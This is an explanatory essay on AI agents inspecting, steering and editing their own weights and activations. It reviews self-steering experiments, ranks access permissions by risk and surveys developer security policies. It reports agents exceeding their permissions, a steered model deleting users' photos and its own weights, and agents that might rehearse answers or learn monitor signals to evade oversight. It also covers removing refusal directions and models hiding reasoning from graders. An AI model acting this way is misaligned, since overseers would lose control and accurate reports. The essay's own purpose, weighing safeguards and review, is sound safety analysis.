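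Shared representations could also mislead the agent. It might start with a wrong belief about itself and choose tests that fit that belief. Some target models in *Pando* similarly learned to give false reasons for their decisions.

A different editor, since it has the weights, could also run the copy, ask it what might be causing a fault, and test the suggestions. Fan and colleagues' harness has the target answer only practice problems, so the editor would need one that allows such questions. It could then obtain any hypothesis the self-editor could, and the self-editor's remaining advantage would be needing a few fewer runs.

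## Experiments that give a model a tool to change its own running activations

A model can also steer its own activations as it runs, if given a tool to do so. In the experiments so far, models didn't use these tools on ordinary maths problems unless the prompt required it. They used them more when a simulated user kept rejecting their answers, or when researchers had steered them in a negative direction. It is hard to tell what the models were responding to, because steering also affects how they judge its effects.

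### Forty steering vectors

In *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026), Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 40 steering vectors. Some represented moods, such as calm or anxious, and others represented ways of thinking, such as focused or creative. Many were named after real or fictional drugs. To make most of the vectors, the researchers had a language model write about 150 short stories with a narrator in the relevant state, then compared the Qwen model's average activations on those stories with its average activations on neutral ones. They ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon and warn readers that the work is rough.

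In free-play sessions, the model could call `take_drug` with a name and a dose, or `clear_effects` to stop the steering. The prompt described the vectors as drugs, cognitive aids or just vectors. In placebo sessions, the tool did nothing. In early trials, models often took doses so high that they got stuck in repetitive loops and could no longer call `clear_effects`. The researchers therefore added a monitor that cleared the steering the first time the output degraded and ended the session the second time.

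Both models chose creative, focused and curious about twice as often as any other vector. Qwen3-32B picked a similar mix of positive and negative vectors whether the steering was real or a placebo, so it was probably choosing vectors by their names. Qwen3-8B picked negative vectors, such as melancholic, roughly three times as often with real steering as with placebo. It might prefer them, but steering a model towards melancholy may also just make it more likely to write the word "melancholic" in its next tool call. The models also acted intoxicated under placebo, so their descriptions of an effect are weak evidence that the steering had any.

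In about 1,000 runs on GSM8K problems, the models never steered themselves when the tools were optional. When the prompt required them to, they mostly chose "focused" or "creative". Steering left Qwen3-32B's accuracy at about 82 to 84 per cent but lowered Qwen3-8B's by up to 42 percentage points.

In another task, a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, whether or not it was right. Qwen3-8B steered itself in up to 68 per cent of these runs, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 10 per cent. UK AISI describes this as self-medication, but Qwen3-8B reached the high rate only with a sarcastic user. With an aggressive user the rate was about 10 per cent, the same as with a neutral one, which is odd if the model was seeking relief from hostile treatment. Its second most common choice was a vector called `dumbed_down`, which it almost never chose in free play. But the list of vectors was much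 shorter in this task, so the model was more likely to choose any given one.

The post originally claimed to be the first work of this kind. A correction now credits Scott Sauers and three colleagues, who published a similar experiment in April 2026. Two of them, Janus and Antra Tessera, founded Anima Labs, a research institute in San Francisco. The team gave Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a tool that immediately steered one sparse autoencoder feature in its own activations. According to the method quoted in a reader's comment under the UK AISI post, Kimi could use the tool as often as it liked and was told to ignore the emotional subject matter and infer its own internal state. It then gave a score from 0 to 100 comparing how it felt with and without steering. This score can't show whether the steering changed Kimi's state or only how it answered the question.

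### Recognising a vector from its traces

UK AISI also tested whether the models could identify a vector without seeing any text written under its influence. A model stores intermediate results for each token of a conversation in the KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. Steering changes these stored results, so traces remain after the steering stops.

The software inserted a fixed placeholder where the model's steered reply would have gone. It then switched the steering off and asked the model which of ten vectors it had taken. In a control condition, the software also cleared the traces of steering from the cache, and the models did about as well as chance (10 per cent). Leaving the traces in place raised the probability of the correct answer by 14.3 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 8.2 points for Qwen3-8B. About 4.5 points of the larger model's gain came from adding a short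 essay arguing that language models can introspect.

As with concept injection, the models had some information about the change but usually couldn't name it. Even Qwen3-32B gave the correct answer a probability of only about one in four. These figures may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers set each vector's dose to the level at which the models best identified it in a small preliminary test.

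### A tool that nobody explains

A name like "focused" tells a model what to expect. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this by giving OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a tool without saying what it did. The tool steered the model along a direction for valence, meaning how positive or negative a state is. To find the direction v, they compared activations on 224 passages about positive states, such as contentment, with activations on 224 about negative states, such as dread. They also removed the main directions along which neutral passages vary. Steering changed the hidden state h to

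h′ = h + d ρ R v / ‖v‖

where d is the dose, R is the typical length of a hidden state on neutral text, and ρ is the strongest setting at which the model still wrote coherently. For OLMo-2-32B, ρ was 0.30. If R were 10, a dose of −0.5 would add a vector of length 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5, pointing in the negative direction.

Each conversation had four stages:

1. The model wrote two replies without steering.
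2. The researchers told it that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, and it wrote two replies under steering.
3. They told it that the adjustment was off and gave it three tools. `adjust_context` applied the undocumented adjustment to its next reply, `reset_context` cleared any adjustment from its next reply, and `log_status` only recorded a note.
4. In each of eight rounds, they asked how things were going and let it use the tools. The first round had no steering. From the second round on, the software applied the steering unless the model had used a tool to change it.

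The researchers ran 200 conversations in each condition and repeated the test with 16 random directions of the same strength.

| Steering | Rounds in which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full dose | about 35% |
| Negative, half dose | about 21% |
| Positive | 4 to 5% |
| Random directions | about 7% |

The model rarely chose positive steering. After a full positive dose, it called `adjust_context` in the first round of 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 6.5 per cent after random steering and 10 per cent after no steering. The difference between 13.5 and 10 per cent could easily be due to chance.

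OLMo sometimes expressed doubt that the tools could work. In one conversation, it called `adjust_context` but added that the scenario was hypothetical because such tools didn't apply to it. In the next round, it wrote that its analytical abilities had sharpened slightly, which may just be what it expected an adjustment to do. In another conversation, it removed the negative steering and, in the same reply, wrote that it had no personal experiences. Berg and Kaiser therefore rely on how the model used the tools rather than on what it wrote about them.

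The removal rates are good evidence that negative steering makes the model more likely to call `reset_context`, but weaker evidence that the model was trying to escape a bad state. The model could have been reacting to its own gloomy replies, which it could see, and Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this design doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden state. Negative steering might also directly make the model more likely to use words like "reset". One could test this by giving the removal tool a neutral name and adding a tool called "reset" that leaves the steering on.

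The researchers also measured seeking in a round without steering but measured removal while the model was steered, so some of the difference between the two could come from the effect of steering on the model's decisions.

Steering can change a model's decisions. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 models along a direction for pain and let them press buttons described as deleting the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Steered and fine-tuned models chose these buttons in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, against 0 to 5 per cent without steering, even when pressing brought no relief. When the steered 32B model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mainly disrupted the model's avoidance of harm. The model answered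 about 69 per cent of factual questions correctly with or without steering, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the change.

### Effects that last after the steering stops

Switching the steering off may not return a model to its earlier judgement. In Berg and Kaiser's main experiment, a model wrote six short descriptions of each of two zones with meaningless names, without any steering. The software then reprocessed the text, steering the model only during the passages about one zone. With the steering off again, the model chose a zone to continue in. The text was the same with or without steering, so any difference in the choice could only come from the cache.

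In one OLMo conversation, positive steering raised the odds of choosing the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested.

For three models, the researchers changed the descriptions so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. Steering still affected the model's own choice about as much. In another test, the models also predicted that someone who had visited neither zone would prefer the one with positive steering. They seem to have treated the steering as a fact about the zone. Similarly, an agent that steers itself while reviewing code might mistake the effect of the steering for the quality of the code.

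### Recovering while still steered

A steered model can sometimes detect that its answer has gone wrong. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to optics.

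Llama restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered trials and improved it in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8 per cent. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8 per cent.

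A control experiment suggests that Llama detects off-topic answers from the text it has already produced. McKenzie and colleagues had Llama continue the beginnings of off-topic answers without steering. It corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on how much of the answer it received, and about 95 per cent of those corrections succeeded. In the matching steered trials, it corrected itself in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded.

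However, Llama may do more than react to the text. After it corrected itself, its answers scored 54.5 on average under continued steering. When the researchers instead gave it an equally long on-topic passage to continue, its steered continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement after a correction. Selection could explain part of the rest, because they count a recovery only if the last attempt is better than the first, and the continuations from inserted passages had no such filter.

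### Judging a change from inside it

When a model steers itself and then rates the result, the rating mixes a change in the output with a change in the judge. Write x₀ for an answer produced without steering and x₁ for one produced with it. Let s₀(x) be the score that the unsteered model gives to an answer x, and s₁(x) the score that the steered model gives it. If the model rates each answer in the state in which it wrote it, the apparent improvement is

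s₁(x₁) − s₀(x₀) = [s₀(x₁) − s₀(x₀)] + [s₁(x₁) − s₀(x₁)]

The first bracket is the change in the answer's quality by a fixed standard, and the second is the change in the standard. Suppose the unsteered model scores the original answer 6 and the steered answer 4, but the steered model scores the steered answer 7. The model's own scores would rise by 1 point, although the answer became 2 points worse by the unsteered model's standard.

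An agent that works on a copy avoids this problem. It can steer the copy, collect the answers and rate them with its own activations unchanged, as Fan and colleagues' editor kept its original weights while it tested edits. The unsteered agent may still judge badly, but it applies the same standard to both answers. An agent that has already steered itself would need the software to process the conversation again without steering, because traces of the steering stay in the cache after the tool is switched off. Grading against known answers also works because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. This is how the GSM8K scores showed that steering had harmed Qwen3-8B.

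An agent that steers a copy too strongly can also still stop it, whereas the models that steered themselves too strongly in UK AISI's early trials could no longer call the tool that would have restored them. According to McKenzie and colleagues, a model might also resist a change it had deliberately made to itself, because it can't tell helpful steering from harmful steering.

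## Which permissions it takes, and whether to grant them

"Access to its own weights" covers at least six permissions, from prompting a copy to deploying an edited one. A developer can grant them one at a time, and most self-inspection needs only the first few. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that limit what agents can access, but none appears to let an internal agent read the weights of a model in use. The case for granting access is strongest for work on isolated copies and weakest for replacing the model that people rely on.

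### Six permissions in order of risk

| Permission | What it allows | Computing needed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query a copy | Testing its behaviour on new prompts | A server that runs the copy | The agent could rehearse answers that look harmless to a monitor |
| Read activations through an interface | Finding directions, training probes, testing steering | The same server, plus storage for recordings | The agent could learn which internal signals a monitor uses |
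| Read the weight files | Finding damaged matrices, tracing connections, comparing checkpoints | Storage and an ordinary processor | The weights could leak |
| Write to a scratch copy | Testing whether an edit has the predicted effect | Storage for the changed matrices, plus test runs | A harmful edit could do well in a narrow test |
| Run training | Making adapters and sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning the copy | Far more memory than running the model | The copy could gain abilities or habits that nobody has reviewed |
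| Replace the model in use | No further inspection | Almost none beyond the tests | Every user gets the edit and any harm it does |

Ranking the permissions by the hardware they need gives a different order from ranking them by risk. Reading the files of Qwen3.5-27B takes 54 gigabytes of storage and no GPU, but running a copy on even one prompt normally takes a GPU. Training needs the most hardware. With Adam, a common training method, the software stores each weight at two levels of precision, along with its gradient (which shows how to adjust the weight) and two running averages. This takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 432 gigabytes for this model, before counting activations. Training an adapter takes much less memory because the original weights stay fixed.

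A developer who wants an agent to inspect itself never has to grant the last permission, since it doesn't let the agent learn anything more. Training is often unnecessary too, because an agent can use published autoencoders and adapters, and Fan and colleagues' editor worked without any training.

Adding the fourth permission to the third increases risk less than readers might infer from the table, because an agent that can read a whole checkpoint and save files can already make a changed copy. The risk depends more on where the agent can run that copy and whether anything can leave the machine.

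### What an interface can do without the weight files

An interface is a short list of functions that run on the model's server and return only their results. The documentation for Seer gives an example with two functions for a copy of Gemma 2 9B. One returns the number of layers, the width of the hidden state and the size of the vocabulary. The other takes a text and returns the last layer's hidden state, averaged over the tokens. The agent runs on another machine and can't call anything else.

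Three more functions would cover much of what an agent does when it studies a copy. One would return averages from any layer, which the agent could use to find directions and train probes. Another would add a chosen vector to the hidden state, so the agent could steer the copy. A third would run a published autoencoder on the server and return the active features, so the agent wouldn't have to handle millions of numbers.

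An interface can even test direction removal without changing any weights. For a matrix W, an input x, a unit direction u and a fraction α,

(W − α u uᵀ W)x = Wx − α u (uᵀ W x)

The left side is the output of the edited matrix. The right side is the output of the original matrix minus part of its component along u. The server can do this subtraction while the copy runs, and the agent supplies only u, α and the name of the layer. In the earlier example, W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), u is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α is 0.5. For the input (1, 2), the original output is (1, 2, 3), which has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along u. Subtracting half of that component, 1.1u = (0.66, 0.88, 0), gives (0.34, 1.12, 3). The edited matrix, with rows (0.82, −0.24), (−0.24, 0.68) and (1, 1), gives the same result.

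Fan and colleagues' 27B model significantly improved itself with three edits, two of which were of this kind. The third changed a setting in 48 layers, and repairing the damaged copy depended on comparing the sizes of weights. An interface could support both, but only if its author thought to include the necessary functions, such as one that returns the ratio of a matrix's largest weight to its median weight. Seer's documentation recommends full access for exploration and a fixed set of functions for controlled experiments. One compromise is to let the agent propose new functions, which a person reviews before adding them to the server.

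The replies still reveal something about the weights, because the weights determine the activations. For Qwen3.5-27B, one layer's average hidden state has 5,120 numbers, or about 10 kilobytes. An agent would need about 5.3 million such replies to receive as many bytes as the checkpoint contains. This is only a rough guide because some requests reveal more than others, so a developer with valuable weights would also want to limit the number of requests and log them. A log of function calls is also much easier to review than the hundreds of Python scripts that an agent with full access can write.

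### Who can grant access

Anyone with suitable hardware can give an agent all six permissions for an open-weight model. Fan and colleagues report that each session behind their largest gains took a few hours on a single GPU, and they expect that improving a model may come to take "a conversation rather than a training run". Developers such as Meta and Alibaba can't take back files that people have downloaded, so everyone who runs a copy decides separately what access to give an agent. If one company lets an agent replace the model on its server, the change affects that company's users but not anyone else's copy.

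With a closed model, an outside customer can usually grant only the first permission, and even then may not know which checkpoint is in use. The developer has to grant the rest. A closed model may have millions of users on one set of weights, so replacing them with a bad version would do more harm than the same mistake on a private server.

The risk of an edit also depends on where the model's safeguards are. Some are trained into its weights, and others are separate programs, such as the classifiers that distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Editing Fable 5's weights would leave those classifiers in place. An open model run without a separate filter has only the safeguards in its weights, which an edit can change.

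### What developers and authorities have published

Anthropic treats AI systems as possible insider threats in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that took effect in July. The company plans to collect logs of all critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". The plan is part of a roadmap of what Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

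Anthropic also makes recommendations for the whole industry, though it says it can't commit to following them on its own. Once AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, it recommends that companies limit the opportunities for sabotage through compartments, restrictions and code review. At the next threshold, when AI could replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, it recommends protecting models against unauthorised changes, with controls that bind even the chief executive. An agent that installed its own edit without approval would be making such a change. The recommendation doesn't specify when a company should approve an agent's edit.

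Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is more specific about weights. A second employee has to approve requests for access, and staff with privileged accounts have to log in again every hour. Only approved devices can connect to systems that hold weights, and limits on outgoing data make copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice.

Anthropic did not design these controls to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The definition was probably written with people in mind, but if AI systems also count as insiders, it would cover an agent with permission to read its own weights, and the controls would not be meant to stop that agent. A limit on outgoing data would also do little to control edits, because edits can be small. GPT-6 Astra's edit to the small Qwen model, written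 as one direction and 128 strengths, takes up about 2.3 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security parts of that document, notes that offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computing clusters. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The case shows that an agent's access can be broader than a company intends, though it doesn't establish that the agents could read weights.

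Anthropic's non-binding security plans from October 2024, still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include tools that let human researchers work "without direct access to model weights". Anyone who needed the weights would get temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary. The same approach would suit agents, since an activation interface also lets them work without direct access to the weights.

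OpenAI's recent guidelines focus on training and containment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards). Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and monitoring that can automatically pause a run. The guidelines don't cover models in internal or external use, so they don't settle what a finished model may do with its own checkpoint.

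OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also covers later stages. Each model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes that restrict their privileges, on virtual machines in clusters with no internet connection. It also has its strongest models try to break out. But the company writes that it learned not to rely on sandboxes alone after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026. This matters for self-inspection because isolating a copy protects against harm only if the isolation holds.

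Governments' rules mostly concern theft and oversight. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, including models that copy out their own weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows the code and a similar California law. It applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. An agent that edited its own weights inside OpenAI could be one of those internal models, depending on what the edit did.

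In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, ranked by the attackers that a company's defences should stop. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the most dangerous capabilities, which means stopping most standard operations by leading state-level attackers. The scale helps a company decide how well to protect its weights, but it gives less guidance on whether an agent with a legitimate reason should be able to open them.

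Neither the main text of Anthropic's policy nor its February list of weight controls includes permission for internal agents to read production weights. OpenAI's published guidance doesn't appear to grant it either. Neither company appears to have explicitly banned it, and their internal practice may differ from what they publish.

### The case for granting access

Agents given little description of what was wrong have found and reduced faults in a damaged language model and a particle-physics classifier. A developer who discovers a fault in a model normally has to retrain it or work around the problem. If an agent could write a small edit in a few hours, users would get the repair sooner.

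The advantage is smaller for simple faults such as oversized weights, which Yao's fixed program can find without any agent having access to the model. An agent is more useful for faults that nobody has written a program to find, but those are also the cases where it needs the most freedom to explore.

Another benefit is that people can test the parts of a small edit separately, as Fan and colleagues did with the repair. Ordinary training usually changes most of the weights a little, which leaves no comparable list of parts to test. A developer could also apply half of a small edit or undo it exactly. However, people can read an edit without understanding it. The best edit from the 27B model can be stated in one sentence, but nobody has confirmed why it helped.

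Auditing may be the most valuable use. A developer could have an agent check every new checkpoint for traces of narrow extra training, as in Minder and colleagues' experiment, at a scale human researchers couldn't match. According to the Hindustan Times, some observers of the MIT work hoped AI systems could help people look inside future models and catch misbehaviour early. Fazl Barez doubted that the results showed new abilities, but he shares this hope, and told the newspaper that if researchers ever reach a comprehensive understanding of frontier models, it will be the happiest day of his life.

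A different model could use the same tools on the same copy, so none of this shows that a model should audit itself. The best argument for self-auditing is that a company's newest model may also be its best interpretability researcher, and a weaker auditor might miss a complicated fault. The company could have the new model propose explanations and tests, and have an older model or a person repeat the measurements and choose some tests of their own.

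### The case against

Fan and colleagues call self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", in which each version of a model builds a better successor. They present this as a reason for interest, but it is also the most common reason for alarm. If an edit makes a model better at editing, the next edit could be better still, and people might have little time to check each version.

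Whether the process runs away depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose the first round gains g and every later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain approaches

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

If the first gain is 1.2 points and each later gain is half the one before (r = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2.4 points. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, though a real score would still have a maximum. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the gains showed no sign of growing over the five rounds. This suggests that present methods soon run out of easy improvements, but it is weak reassurance because it comes from one model working on one skill.

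Refusing an agent access to its weights also wouldn't prevent self-improvement, since the agent can help improve its successor by writing training code or, as in SEAL, training data. Self-rewriting is different mainly because it takes little compute, so a regulator that watches for large training runs wouldn't notice an edit that took a few hours on one GPU.

More immediately, an agent could weaken its own safeguards. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that leads Gemma to refuse requests, which shows that a trained safeguard can depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. An agent could do similar damage by accident. A developer who judges edits only by mathematics scores would count an edit that raises them as a success, even if it also reduces refusals. A test of general knowledge might miss the damage too, as it would have in Tagliabue and colleagues' pain experiment.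 Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some safeguards outside the weights, where the agent can't edit them, and by testing every edited copy for refusals and harmful actions.

Agents also sometimes exceed the permissions people meant to give them. In its February risk report, Anthropic describes rare cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to overwrite the main version of shared code, or used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. Anthropic found nothing in actual use that would significantly contribute to the main sabotage scenarios it considered. Still, a server that blocks the agent from installing an edit is stronger protection than an instruction not to install one.

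The results of an inspection may be hard for people to check, even when every number is correct. Another researcher can rerun the agent's code, but that won't reveal the tests the agent chose not to run. Fan and colleagues could check every code run in nine sessions, but a company with thousands of sessions would probably have to give that job to other agents. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that analysts should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

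Training could make the problem worse. If a developer rewards a model when an inspection finds nothing wrong, the model can earn more reward by behaving well or by becoming harder to inspect. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's training guidelines hold that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could then learn to evade the monitors that read it. A similar rule could keep inspection results out of the training reward. But such rules are easy to break. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the model's reasoning was repeatedly exposed to pressure from grading, according to thezvi.

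### Whether inspection and editing belong together

Some critics oppose ever letting a model examine its own weights, trace its mistakes to their causes and propose changes. They argue that people understand neural networks poorly, so a model with these abilities could come to understand itself better than its overseers do. It might then hide a harmful goal from them, or change itself in pursuit of that goal. These critics are not reassured if the developer wants self-inspection for safety, because the same tools would also make the model more capable.

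One reply is that inspecting oneself and strategically editing oneself are different abilities, and the first doesn't automatically lead to the second. The critics agree, but point out that the same companies are developing both and intend to use them together. The experiments so far partly support the reply. Fan and colleagues' smaller models could read their weights but not improve them, and the harness could give the larger model both abilities without letting it replace the model in use. That separation lasts only as long as the developer maintains it, and the developer will face commercial pressure to remove a step that slows improvement.

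Another reply is that a model nobody can inspect is also dangerous, so oversight may require some form of self-inspection. The critics would rather people build tools for supervising present systems and not try to build systems smarter than humans. Their position is consistent, but it gives little guidance to someone who already has a capable model and must decide how to check it. Giving an agent read-only access to an isolated copy could help that person without committing anyone to building a stronger model.

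Real networks may also be too complicated for a model to trace its behaviour through the weights. The critics accept that this would reduce the danger, but it would also reduce the benefit for safety. They don't estimate how much self-inspection would raise the risk. Without an estimate, it is hard to compare the danger of an agent that knows its own weights with the danger of a fault that only such an agent would have found.

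An older proposal would bar laboratories from letting an AI study itself or any copy of itself. Its supporters worried that a system could use interpretability to improve itself rapidly. One objection was that the system could train a similar model and study that instead. Supporters answered that separate training would give the second model different weights and perhaps different goals, so the system would learn less from it than from its own checkpoint. In Li and colleagues' experiment, though, Llama 3 could explain the features of Llama 3.1 about as well as Llama 3.1 could. A ban limited to exact copies might therefore still let an AI study closely related models that are nearly as informative. Nobody could enforce either that ban or a broader one on open-weight models.

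### Human confirmation of new versions

Fan and colleagues take a middle position, letting the model inspect and edit a copy but asking that a person confirm each new version before anyone uses it. The person therefore decides at the last permission, where an error would start to affect users. This also fits existing practice, since OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights.

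The reviewer needs good evidence for the decision to be worthwhile. The agent's explanation isn't enough, because a clear explanation can be wrong. The reviewer should at least see the changed matrices, the full log of failed attempts, and results on problems the agent couldn't use while making the edit. Another model or team should also run tests of its own choosing, including some of behaviour the edit was not supposed to change.

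These tests have to be large to rule out rare harm. Suppose the edited model gives no harmful answer in n independent tests. The highest harm rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 tests without a single harmful answer. Even then, the result applies only to prompts like the ones in the tests. A model that misbehaves after one unusual phrase could pass all of them.

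Small risks also add up when a model edits itself repeatedly. If each approved edit has a 2 per cent chance of containing harm the reviewer missed, the chance of at least one harmful edit in 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss a slow decline, because each change might be too small to detect. The reviewer should therefore also compare each new version with the original model, and the operator should keep the original weights where the agent can't change them.
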